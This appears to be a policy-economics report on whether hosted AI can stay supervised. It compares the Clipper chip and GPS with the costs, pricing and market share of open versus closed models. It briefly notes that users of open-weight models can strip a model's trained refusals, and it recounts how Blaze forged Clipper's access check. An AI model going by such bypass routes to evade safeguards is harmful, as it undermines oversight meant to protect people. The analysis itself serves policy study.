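In 1992 AT&T announced a device, priced at a little over $1,000, that plugged into a telephone and scrambled calls. Officials worried that criminals would buy it and make wiretaps useless. They persuaded AT&T to replace its original cipher with a chip designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), and the White House announced the plan on April 16, 1993. Using the chip would be voluntary, and other encryption remained legal.

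Each Clipper chip contained its own secret key. The government kept a copy split into two parts, one at NIST and the other at an office of the Treasury, and each part was useless alone. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a temporary key to encrypt it. Each chip also sent a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the chip's secret key. Police with a warrant could record the call, read the serial number, get the two parts of the secret key from the agencies, decrypt the temporary key and listen. To stop people from leaving out the block, the chips were designed not to work unless they received one that passed a check.

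The Clipper chip improved on its main lawful rival, the government's existing standard cipher DES, by using 80-bit keys instead of 56-bit ones. An eavesdropper without access to the stored keys would have had about 17 million times as many possibilities to try. But the NSA kept the chip's cipher secret, so only a small group of invited outside experts could check it for weaknesses.

The government supported the chip by buying about 9,000 of the AT&T devices for the FBI, partly to seed the market. This made some sense, because an encrypted call needs a compatible device at each end, so a device becomes much more useful as more people own one. The government also promised to make exports easy. At the time, American companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, so a company that accepted government access could sell much stronger protection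 abroad.

AT&T is usually said to have sold about 17,000 of the devices. Roughly 8,000 of those went to buyers other than the FBI, in a country with well over 100 million telephone lines. Hardly any owner would have known another, so the network effect never started.

Meanwhile, people who wanted privacy could encrypt their messages for free with PGP, which the programmer Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. It kept no key for the government, and it soon spread around the world. In 1995 Zimmermann released PGPfone, which encrypted calls made through a computer, also without a key for the government. In a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed the Clipper chip after hearing what it was. Foreign buyers had even less reason to want a telephone that the American government could unlock.

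The control could also be bypassed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, noticed that the check on the block of data was only 16 bits long, so one random block in 65,536 would pass. His equipment took about 0.04 seconds per attempt, so it could find a false block in roughly 40 minutes on average. Someone with a false block could use the NSA's cipher without letting the police decrypt the messages. The delay made this awkward for telephone calls, but it would have mattered much less for stored files or email. Similarly, users of open-weight models can remove a model's trained refusals and keep its abilities.

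The government retreated in stages. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore told Congress that the government would consider other approaches for computer networks. In 1995 it proposed that private companies could hold the keys and that software could replace the chip, and in 1996 it offered easier exports to companies that promised to build in a way to recover keys. In January 2000 it dropped most of the limits on exporting strong encryption.

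The sales figures alone don't prove that people rejected the control, since few people in the 1990s wanted to pay $1,000 for any scrambled telephone. The later proposals are better evidence. They removed the secret cipher, the government's own possession of the keys and the cost of the chip, yet most of the industry still resisted them. These proposals still let someone else read the message, which customers were buying encryption to prevent. AI is different because most people use a hosted model to write or program, not to hide anything. But businesses that send it their confidential documents may feel more like the telephone buyers did.

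Critics also doubted that Clipper would reach criminals, asking why a drug dealer or terrorist would choose a telephone that the FBI could listen to. Officials replied that criminals kept using ordinary telephones even though they knew about wiretaps. That was true, but ordinary telephones were already in every home, and Clipper could have caught careless criminals only once it was equally common. Internal documents released in 1995 show that the FBI had concluded before Clipper was announced that a voluntary scheme would not be enough, and that the law would have to require government access in all encryption products.

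### GPS and Galileo

The US military built GPS, a network of satellites whose signals let a receiver work out its position. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board, and the Reagan administration promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. The signal has always been free for civilians, so no competitor could have charged less.

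The military kept a more accurate signal for itself. From 1990 it also added errors to the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability, so that an enemy could not use it to aim weapons precisely. A civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 meters. But GPS satellites only transmit, so the United States could not monitor individual users or cut one of them off. It could make the civilian signal worse for everyone or jam it in one area, so GPS was only partly a controllable option.

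The deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal also caused problems for the US government. During the Gulf War of 1991, the army was short of military receivers and sent its troops thousands of civilian ones, so the government had to switch the errors off. Users also found a way around the errors. A receiver at a precisely known spot can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to others nearby. In the 1990s, the US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, which corrected the errors along the coast and gave positions accurate to about 10 meters.

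In 1996 President Clinton promised to end Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of the civilian GPS signal, within ten years. On May 1, 2000, he announced that it would stop that night, and civilian GPS became up to ten times more accurate. In 2007 the government said that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the signal this way. The government made its commitment about as convincing as possible by giving up the equipment, but a provider of supervised AI cannot make a similar commitment.

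Europe decided to build its own system anyway. The European Commission proposed Galileo in February 1999, while the errors were still in place. Transport ministers released the main development money in March 2002, almost two years after the errors stopped, so they could not have been trying to escape a bad signal. Supporters of Galileo argued that European aircraft, power networks and banks would come to rely on satellite timing and positioning, and that a foreign military could still withdraw the service in a crisis. French President Jacques Chirac warned that Europe would otherwise become a vassal of the United States. American officials lobbied against the project, which may have helped its supporters' case.

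Galileo was slow and expensive. Private investors were supposed to pay for much of it, but that plan collapsed in 2007 and the European Union took over the whole cost. The EU budgeted more than €10 billion for Galileo and a smaller related system between 2007 and 2020, and Galileo's first services started only in December 2016. That is a lot to spend on an alternative to GPS, which is free, but Europeans wanted contracts for their space industry and a secure signal for their own governments as well as independence.

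Few users left GPS when Galileo became available. Modern phones receive both systems, along with Russia's and China's, and most owners don't know which satellites they are using. Measured by users, GPS is as successful as ever, but the United States can no longer deny Europe satellite navigation just by changing its own signal. It would have to jam Galileo too, and it ensured in a 2004 agreement on radio frequencies that it could do this locally in wartime without disrupting its own military signal. Much like Europe, a company that buys hosted AI and keeps an open model ready would still have an alternative if its provider restricted the service.

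| Case | Price to the user | How visible the control was | Could users build a substitute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear fuel** | Low until the 1970s, later above rivals' | High: inspections and export licenses | Yes, for groups of rich countries, over many years | Near monopoly until the early 1970s, then a steady loss of share; inspections survived |
| **Clipper chip** | A little over $1,000 per device | High: the government announced that it would hold the keys | Yes, free software already existed | About 17,000 sold, more than half to the FBI |
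| **GPS** | Free | Low for most users, high for foreign governments | Only for large powers, at a cost of billions | Users stayed, but Europe built Galileo and the US gave up deliberate errors |

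## What it costs to run a hosted model and a downloaded one

A machine that runs an AI model costs about the same per hour whether it serves one person or sixty, so hosting a model for many people is much cheaper per person than running it for one, even without a subsidy. But anyone with enough customers gets this advantage, including companies that host open models.

### Why sharing a machine makes AI cheap

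A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does arithmetic with them. Reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so a chip that serves one person leaves most of its computing power unused. If 64 people each need their next token, the chip can read the weights once and use them for all 64, which engineers call *batching*.

Suppose a model takes up 70 gigabytes and runs on a chip that reads 4.8 terabytes per second, as Nvidia's H200 does. The chip can read the whole model about 69 times per second, so a single user gets at most 69 tokens per second, or about 247,000 per hour. Assuming the chip rents for $3 an hour, those tokens cost about $12 per million. With 64 users, the chip produces nearly 4,400 tokens per second for the same rent, and the cost falls to about 19 cents per million. Both costs are proportional to the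 assumed rent.

NVIDIA advertises 20,000 tokens per second on a single chip for Muse Glimmer, a small open model from Meta with 30 billion weights, which gives an idea of how much batching matters in practice. Even if each weight took up only half a byte, the chip would have to read 300 terabytes per second to give one user that speed. The figure must therefore be a total across many requests, or include text that the model reads as well as text that it writes.

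### What the simple sum leaves out

A model also stores working notes on each user's text so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Users can share the weights but not these notes. If each of the 64 users has 1 gigabyte of notes, the chip reads 134 gigabytes per round instead of 70, and the cost of a million tokens rises from 19 to 36 cents. Long documents cost much more. With 10 gigabytes of notes each, only seven users fit beside the model in the H200's 141 gigabytes of memory, and a million tokens cost about $3.50.

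Machines also sit idle at night and between bursts of work. If the chip serves its 64 users 40% of the time and sits idle the rest, the cost rises from 36 cents to 91 cents. A lone user who kept the same chip busy 40% of the time would pay about $31.

Staff account for a much larger share of costs at a small firm running a downloaded model than at a large host. Renting one chip all year costs about $26,000. If looking after it takes half the time of an engineer who earns $200,000, the firm spends almost four times as much on the engineer as on the chip. For a host that rents 10,000 chips at the same price and employs 200 such engineers, salaries add only about 15% to the cost of the chips.

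| What the calculation includes | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| **One user, chip always busy** | $12.15 |
| **64 users, weights only** | $0.19 |
| **With 1 GB of notes per user** | $0.36 |
| **With the chip busy 40% of the time** | $0.91 |
| **With a large host's staff** | $1.05 |

This calculation stops holding somewhere in the hundreds of users, where the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights and each additional user makes everyone wait longer. It also covers only the text that the model writes. A chip can process many tokens of a user's question each time it reads the weights, which is the main reason hosts charge less for input than for output.

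The calculation also assumes that every token uses every weight, which is no longer true of most large models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that uses only 42 billion of them for each token. Fernandez (2026) explains in *Muse Spark Open* that the model's layers contain 256 specialized parts, called experts, and send each token to eight of them.

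Different users' tokens go to different experts, so 64 users need most of the model between them. If the choice of experts is random, one round for 64 users reads about 711 billion weights, or 11 billion per token, about a quarter of what a lone user needs. With 1,000 users, a round reads the entire model, but that is less than 1 billion weights per token. A model of this kind therefore suits someone working alone at a desktop machine or a host with thousands of customers better than a firm with a few dozen users.

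### Open models get the same savings

A third-party host of an open-weight model can fill its machines with many customers' requests, just as OpenAI or Anthropic does, and it has no training costs to recover. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that once a model's weights are public, the cost of renting chips limits what hosts can charge, because no single seller can set the price. The developer of a closed model can set its price, and according to ModelIndex's *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), Anthropic's newest general model had the same standard price from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

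Hosts of open models sometimes charge identical prices too. Fernandez found that Together AI, Fireworks and OpenRouter all charged the same price for Muse Spark Open in the week after its release. OpenRouter passes requests on to other hosts, so its price is not independent evidence. The other two may already have been selling close to cost, or may have adopted a price that Meta suggested to its launch partners.

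In August 2026, DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap open models had held down prices for everyone else, warned of a large increase in its API prices. It had sold its V4-Pro model at a 75% discount since launch, and VibecodedThis (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's V4-Pro Discount Is Now the Official Price* that DeepSeek made the discount permanent at the end of May. Investing.com's *DeepSeek warns of 'significant' price hike for its API services* (2026) linked the warning to fast-growing demand.

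Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) gives the old and new prices in yuan per million tokens. Cached input is text that the service has processed before, such as the earlier part of a conversation.

| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Before | Peak hours | Off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cached input** | 0.025 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| **New input** | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| **Output** | 6 | 27 | 13.5 |

The largest rise, 1,100%, was for cached input. This matters most to people who run AI agents, since an agent resends much of the same text at each step. DeepSeek (2026) said that the cheaper off-peak rate would give customers more flexibility to schedule their work. The lower rate should also help fill machines that would otherwise be idle. Peak hours cover only 35 of the 168 hours in a week and follow the Chinese working day. An office in New York therefore pays the lower rate all day, and its output price slightly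 more than doubled, while a Beijing office's rose four and a half times.

At peak times, output from V4-Pro now costs 14% more than the list price before the discount. A deep discount followed by a price rise once customers have arrived looks like penetration pricing, but a chip shortage would produce the same pattern. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, ran short of chips that summer, and Taboga reports that it temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because it could not serve them all.

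Open weights let customers avoid part of DeepSeek's price increase by using another host. *DeepSeek Peak-Tier Pricing Is Now Live, Plus Two BytePlus-Relayed Legacy Snapshots* (2026), a notice from APIYI, which resells access to models, listed an April version of DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash that ran on the cloud service BytePlus. This version cost less than DeepSeek's own service for input and output, though more for cached input. Users of a closed model can't switch hosts this way without changing models.

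### Prices per token and costs per task

The leading closed models also became cheaper in late 2026. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported a price cut from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later, OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. The DeepSeek prices below come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* as it stood in September, and the Kimi prices come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The last column is the average price for someone who sends three tokens for each one they receive.

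| Model | Weights | Input, per million | Output, per million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Closed | $8 | $40 | $16 |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | Closed | $8 | $40 | $16 |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | Closed | $2 | $10 | $4 |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** | Not released by late October | $2 | $10 | $4 |
| **Muse Spark Open** | Open | $1.25 | $4.25 | $2 |
| **DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak** | Open | $1.32 | $3.96 | $1.98 |
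| **DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak** | Open | $0.66 | $1.98 | $0.99 |

These prices can be misleading because models use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job. Most now write out long reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for all of it. Taboga compared token prices with the cost of running each model through every test in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in the summer of 2026.

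| Model | Output price, per million | Cost of all the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5** | $50 | $5,631 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | $30 | $3,443 |
| **Kimi K3** | $15 | $2,437 |
| **GLM-5.2** | $4.40 | $712 |
| **Grok 4.5** | $6 | $640 |

Kimi K3's output cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the tests on it cost only 29% less. Kimi K3 wrote about 130 million tokens, roughly twice the median for other models, and was less than half as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 cost more per token than the open GLM-5.2 but less overall. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that, on a separate test of office work, Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model whose tokens cost two-thirds more.

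A model can also have a higher token price without costing more per task. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September at two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that both cost about the same on coding tasks, because the new model used a third of the tokens. Anthropic cut its token price by a fifth in November, but the cost per task doubled. Artificial Analysis (2026) had put it at $13.04 for the previous model, Fable 5.1, and TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis' figure of $26.54 for the new one.

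Cost per task can vary widely even for a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 has a setting for how hard it works on a problem, and Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.98 per task at the lowest level and $10.04 at the highest, while the score rose from 35 to 58. Whether the higher score is worth paying for depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose an open model costs $0.50 per attempt and fails 40% of the time, a closed one costs $5 and fails 20% of the time, and each failure wastes $30 of staff time. Including failures, the open model then costs an average of $12.50 per attempt and the closed one $11. If each failure wastes only $5, the open model costs $2.50 and the closed one $6.

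Customers who need a top model may ignore a large price difference, but others have no use for such a model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

### A large model on a desk

Meta says Muse Spark Open is the first model of its class that people can run on desktop computers. Meta ran it on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Their memory bandwidth is 1.2 terabytes per second, a quarter of the H200's. That is enough because generating each token for one user requires reading only a small part of the model.

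Two of these machines start at $10,998 without the extra memory, which Apple had not priced when Fernandez checked in October. Meta did not give a speed for two machines, but Apple reported more than 36 tokens per second on four, which cost at least $21,996. If the four ran day and night for three years at that speed, the hardware would cost about $6.50 per million output tokens. A host would charge $8 for a million output tokens and three million input tokens. The extra memory, the electricity and the time the machines spend reading input would probably eliminate the saving. If the machines ran for only two hours a day, the hardware alone would cost nearly $80 per million output tokens.

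A firm could buy a proper server instead. Meta's compressed version of the model needs at least 700 gigabytes of chip memory, and Hugging Face tested it on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Few firms have enough work to keep a server like that in constant use.

Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model for a single server scored ten points below the top model on the Intelligence Index, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla also surveyed 1,411 developers about the obstacles to using open models. The most common answer was the cost of computing, at 27%, but 24% named maintenance and 23% named the difficulty of deploying, hosting or scaling a model, problems that a cheaper chip would not solve.

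Running a model locally can still be far cheaper for some kinds of work. Glenn (2026), in *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models*, used a small open model from Google to answer questions about the contents of databases, such as whether each of thousands of film reviews was positive. The model ran on a gaming graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. All the tests together cost $0.58 at the card's rental price of $0.18 an hour, compared with $226.64 for other systems that used Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash. Glenn's system did as well or better on 57% of the comparisons. It was competitive on text but fell behind on images and sound.

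Part of the saving came from better software, which removed duplicate questions and stopped once it had enough answers. This would also have cut a hosted model's bill. But the card was also cheap because the system could send it many requests at once, up to 32 in one test. Batching needs many requests, but they can all come from one owner. A company that processes millions of similar records therefore gets the savings of a shared machine without sharing it, and a hosted service will find it hard to compete on price.

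### What subsidy would close the gap

GPT-6.2 Sol, a closed model, costs an average of $4 per million tokens, and Muse Spark Open costs $2. For a customer who thinks the two are equally good, somebody would have to pay half the closed model's price to make it as attractive as the open one. This assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, that customers pay list prices and reuse no cached text, and that hosts of the open model don't respond by cutting their prices. Taboga's test costs account for differences in token use, but they are for models from the summer.

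| Closed service | Hosted open model | What the comparison uses | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | Muse Spark Open | Average token price | 50% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Muse Spark Open | Average token price | 88% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | Kimi K3 | Cost of all the tests | 29% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | GLM-5.2 | Cost of all the tests | 79% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | Kimi K3 | Cost of all the tests | 57% |

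The assumption of equal quality is the weakest one, especially for the most expensive models. When Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests in October, the best closed model's lead over the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available, and the best model that people could download scored 32, against 58 for the best closed model. A customer with difficult work may not want the open model even if it is free, so the 88% for Fable 5.2 is far more than most of its present customers would need. For routine work, the comparison with Sol is more realistic.

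Even a subsidy covering only half of every customer's bill would cost about $59 billion a year. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI's at about $50 billion a year, which together come to roughly $117 billion a year. If the lower price led customers to use twice as much, the subsidy would double to $117 billion. These figures leave out Google but include consumer subscriptions, which few people would give up for an open model. The companies could hardly pay for such a discount themselves. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin that quarter was 11%, so halving its prices would have caused a heavy loss unless its costs fell or its sales grew enormously.

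Any such estimate goes out of date quickly. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's best model in September, and by mid-November GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of the subsidies in the table would reduce costs by less than that, and OpenAI did it without public money. But open models are also getting cheaper and better, so the gap may not close.

A funder who mainly wants supervision could spend much less by also accepting hosted open models. For most customers, buying from a host is already much cheaper than running the same model themselves. The subsidy would then only need to cover the cost of safeguards, so that a host could add them without charging more than hosts that lack them.

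## What buyers of AI choose, and how much price moves them

In the summer of 2025, open models were already much cheaper than closed ones and nearly as good on standard tests, but most buyers kept paying for closed models. By late 2026 this preference had reversed on OpenRouter, the marketplace where economists first measured it, though apparently not in large companies. The price difference was about the same before and after, so price alone can't explain the change.

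### The puzzle of 2025

OpenRouter is a marketplace where open and closed models are equally easy to reach. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected its daily figures from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and received about 96% of the spending, although open models cost roughly a sixth as much per token and scored about 90% as well on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

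Some buyers passed over a model that was cheaper and scored better on tests. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA at a price of $0.18 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00. Buyers still ran far more tokens through GPT-4.1. Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and test scores, although some versions of the comparison were too imprecise to rule out chance.

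To estimate what buyers could have saved, Nagle and Yue took each closed model in each week of the summer and looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher. If they found one, they assumed all the closed model's tokens moved to it; otherwise they left the tokens where they were. They repeated this with four tests and with three ways of picking among several candidates (the best score, the lowest price, or the best value). Buyers' bills would have fallen by between 57% and 80%, with a median of about 71%. Applied to an estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025, the median gives a saving of $24.8 billion. Other assumptions give savings from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

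Nagle and Yue treat this figure as the value buyers place on everything except price and test scores, such as reliability or a familiar brand, so it isn't a measure of waste. They also point out that buyers could have made some of the saving by moving to a newer closed model. The calculation assumes that the open model would need the same number of tokens for the same work, which is often false, and that all buyers resemble OpenRouter's.

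The reverse calculation is more useful to someone planning a subsidy. Nagle and Yue estimated that buyers of open models would have paid an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year in total if they had been forced to use the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. If test scores captured everything those buyers wanted, a subsidy of that size could have compensated all of them for switching. In practice it would have cost far more, because closed providers could not have limited the discount to people who would otherwise have bought an open model. Still, the market for open models was small enough in 2025 that subsidizing a switch to closed ones looked affordable.

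### What the price elasticity measures

The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this elasticity is just above one for AI models in the short run. With an elasticity of 1.1, a seller that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens, so its revenue hardly changes. Halving the price slightly more than doubles the number of tokens sold.

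Demirer and colleagues based the estimate only on companies hosting the same open model, often at different prices. They looked at how each host's token volume changed when its price changed from one day to the next. An elasticity near one is surprisingly low, given that the hosts sell identical weights. But some hosts are more than five times as fast as the slowest one offering the same model, and buyers may care about speed too. Nagle and Yue explain that OpenRouter's software also divides requests among hosts partly by price unless the customer chooses a host, so the estimate may partly reflect this routing.

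This narrow comparison fits one version of the strategy, in which a funder pays hosts of open models to log use and refuse dangerous requests. Suppose such a host has 20% of a model's traffic. If it used the funder's money to halve its price, the estimate suggests its share would rise to about 43%, and the rest would stay with hosts that have no such safeguards. A permanent discount would probably attract more customers than a one-day price change, but nobody has measured how many more.

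The elasticity doesn't measure how many buyers would move from an open model to a closed one if the closed one became cheaper. It also overstates how much total use would grow in the short run if every price fell, because some of the tokens a host gains by cutting its price come from its competitors.

Demirer and colleagues also had records of individual firms that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. In any month, more than half of the firms used only one model. The share using several rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent more than 90% of their tokens to one model and were presumably trying out the others. Azure sold a limited range of models, mostly OpenAI's, so a firm that also bought Claude elsewhere would appear to rely on one model more than it did.

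That winter, OpenRouter and one of its backers, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published a larger study, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). It covered more than 100 trillion tokens and used records of each request but not its text. Open models had reached about a third of use by late 2025. Chinese open models' weekly share of tokens had grown from as little as 1.2% to nearly 30% in some weeks. Use stayed up after the excitement of each release, which suggested that customers were doing real work with these models. Aubakirova and colleagues concluded that the split between open and closed models had stabilized, with open models at roughly 30%.

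### The reversal in 2026

That equilibrium lasted a few months at most. In the table below, the "four US labs" rows come from Taboga, who counted the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The "all" rows use the totals and open-model shares in OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

| Week beginning | All tokens, trillions | Closed models' tokens, trillions | Closed share | Closed models counted |
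|---|---|---|---|---|
| **January 20, 2025** | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | Four US labs |
| **December 1, 2025** | 5.4 | 3.7 | 69% | All |
| **January 19, 2026** | 7.5 | 4.6 | 62% | Four US labs |
| **July 20, 2026** | 58 | 13.2 | 23% | Four US labs |
| **November 9, 2026** | 182 | 49 | 27% | All |
| **November 23, 2026** | 250 | 55 | 22% | All |

Between January and July 2026, the four labs' share fell from 62% to 23%, but their tokens nearly tripled while everyone else's grew more than fifteenfold. By late November, customers were using about fifteen times as many closed-model tokens as a year earlier. Some customers must have left closed models, but most of the change in share came from new work that went to open models from the start.

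Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. They had 27% of the tokens in early November, so the average closed token cost about eight times as much as the average open one, up from about six times in the summer of 2025. That increase is hardly enough to have raised the open share from 21% to 73% by itself. OpenRouter attributes the change mainly to quality. In January and February, only a few labs had models that worked well as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Later in the year, open models could do this too. Buyers seem to have responded to the lower price once the cheaper models could do the work.

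This makes an across-the-board subsidy look less promising. A 50% discount would leave closed tokens about four times as expensive as open ones on average, and closing the gap would take a discount of nearly 88%. A smaller discount would help where buyers compare a cheap closed model with an expensive open one, but most of OpenRouter's open tokens now go to very cheap models. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash together handled 91 trillion tokens in a week in early December, nine times as many as Claude Opus 5.5, the most popular American model.

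Agents have made token prices matter more. OpenRouter classifies its customers' access keys by behavior, such as how often they are used to call tools and how quickly requests follow one another. Keys with agent-like behavior accounted for 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. In October, the average request contained 86,200 tokens if it came from an agent and about 3,500 if it came from a person.

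In early January, the agents' owners were paying $1.00 per million tokens, while human users were paying $0.82. By November, the owners were paying $0.12 and human users $0.41. Part of the fall came from discounts on cached text, so the figures overstate how far the owners moved to cheaper models. But anyone running thousands of automated requests has a strong reason to look for savings, and can often get them by changing a setting.

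The effect of price on use is hard to isolate over a longer period. On OpenRouter, from early January to late November 2026, the average price of a paid token fell by 84%, while paid tokens rose 52-fold and spending rose 8.4-fold. Much of this growth would have happened at the old prices, because models improved, new customers arrived and the use of agents spread during the same months. The elasticity of about two implied by these figures therefore overstates the effect of price.

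### How far OpenRouter represents the market

*Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a similar change at Vercel, which hosts websites and apps and sells access to many models. Open models handled 56% of the tokens passing through its service in August 2026, and the average price per token fell by 23.2%. But Vercel's customers are also developers who can switch models easily.

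Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on companies' use of AI, puts open models at 19% of large companies' AI use, up from 11% a year earlier, and at 4% of their AI spending.

| Market | Period | Open share of use | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenRouter** | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| **Vercel** | August 2026 | 56% | – |
| **OpenRouter** | November 2026 | 73–78% | Just over 25% |
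| **Companies surveyed by Menlo** | 2025 | 11% | – |
| **Companies surveyed by Menlo** | 2026 | 19% | 4% |

The companies in Menlo's 2026 report have almost the same open-model share as OpenRouter's customers had in the summer of 2025. They may be about a year behind, in which case the dominance of closed providers among them won't last. They may also need things that OpenRouter's customers don't, such as contracts and support. The rise in their open-model share from 11% to 19% is some evidence that they are following, but spending on closed models was also growing quickly.

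Menlo has a financial interest in the results because it has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. It estimated that companies spent 40% of their 2025 API budgets with Anthropic and 27% with OpenAI. A16z, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies, and The Decoder reports that about 56% of their spending on models went to OpenAI. The two surveys covered different companies and kinds of spending, but in each, the largest share went to a company the sponsor had invested in.

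The sources agree more closely on open models. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a16z's own account of its survey, describes an "emerging oligopoly" that keeps widening its lead. The Decoder adds that more than a third of the companies preferred closed models and that this preference was growing, though most companies still stated no such preference.

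Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter accounted for between 0.3% and 1.06% of the market in 2025. Its share is probably still only a percent or two. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates the marketplace's yearly revenue at $140 million as of July 2026. If all of that came from its fee of about 5.5%, customers were spending roughly $2.5 billion a year through it. Menlo puts companies' total spending on AI at $177 billion, though that figure also includes finished applications.

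Nagle and Yue argued that their result was stronger because OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch, and even these buyers mostly chose closed models. Because OpenRouter attracts such buyers, its 78% share for open models is now almost certainly higher than the share in the whole market.

These figures don't measure how much AI use has escaped supervision, because hosts could still log and refuse requests to the open models that OpenRouter sells. But a given government may not trust those hosts, especially as so many of the models are Chinese. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the six most-used Chinese models alone accounted for 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in one November week.

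None of this data covers models run on people's own machines, which is the use that nobody can stop. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Even for hosted models, Lambert relies on data from a few specialist companies and OpenRouter, because the big cloud providers don't seem to publish how much of their business comes from open models.

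Mozilla's survey of developers better shows what happens after someone tries an open model. It found that 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and 50% used both. But developers put open models to work in finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this gap to a lack of good tools rather than a lack of money, because bigger companies did no better than small ones. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so it had no obvious motive to find that open models lag.

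Developers who had given up on open models cited cost and legal compliance about as often as those still using them, but they complained more about the practical problems of running the models. A subsidy for hosted AI would not have changed their minds, since they had already left for reasons other than price. Spending the same money on making the supervised service easier to set up might be more effective.

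### What holds buyers and what frees them

Taboga argues that customers buy a service, which includes both the model's weights and the software that gives the model its instructions, lets it use tools and recovers from its mistakes. A company that adopts a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code has to decide what the agent may change, and has to connect it to the systems that test and release the company's software. Staff write prompts that suit one model and tests for its typical errors. The company has to redo much of this work if it switches to a different model.

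Some customers, such as banks, hospitals and public agencies, also want a supplier they can hold responsible, one that will say where it keeps their data, let auditors in and accept liability if something goes wrong. A downloaded model comes with none of this. But a large cloud company that hosts an open model can make the same promises, so these needs tie customers to hosted AI in general rather than to closed models. This kind of loyalty is the most useful for keeping AI use supervised.

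Other reasons for staying are less durable. Nagle and Yue met organizations that believed an open model would reveal their data to competitors, or that a foreign government could read requests to a Chinese model even when it ran on their own machines. The developer receives nothing when a model runs on the buyer's machines, although the weights may have other flaws. These buyers may leave once somebody corrects them.

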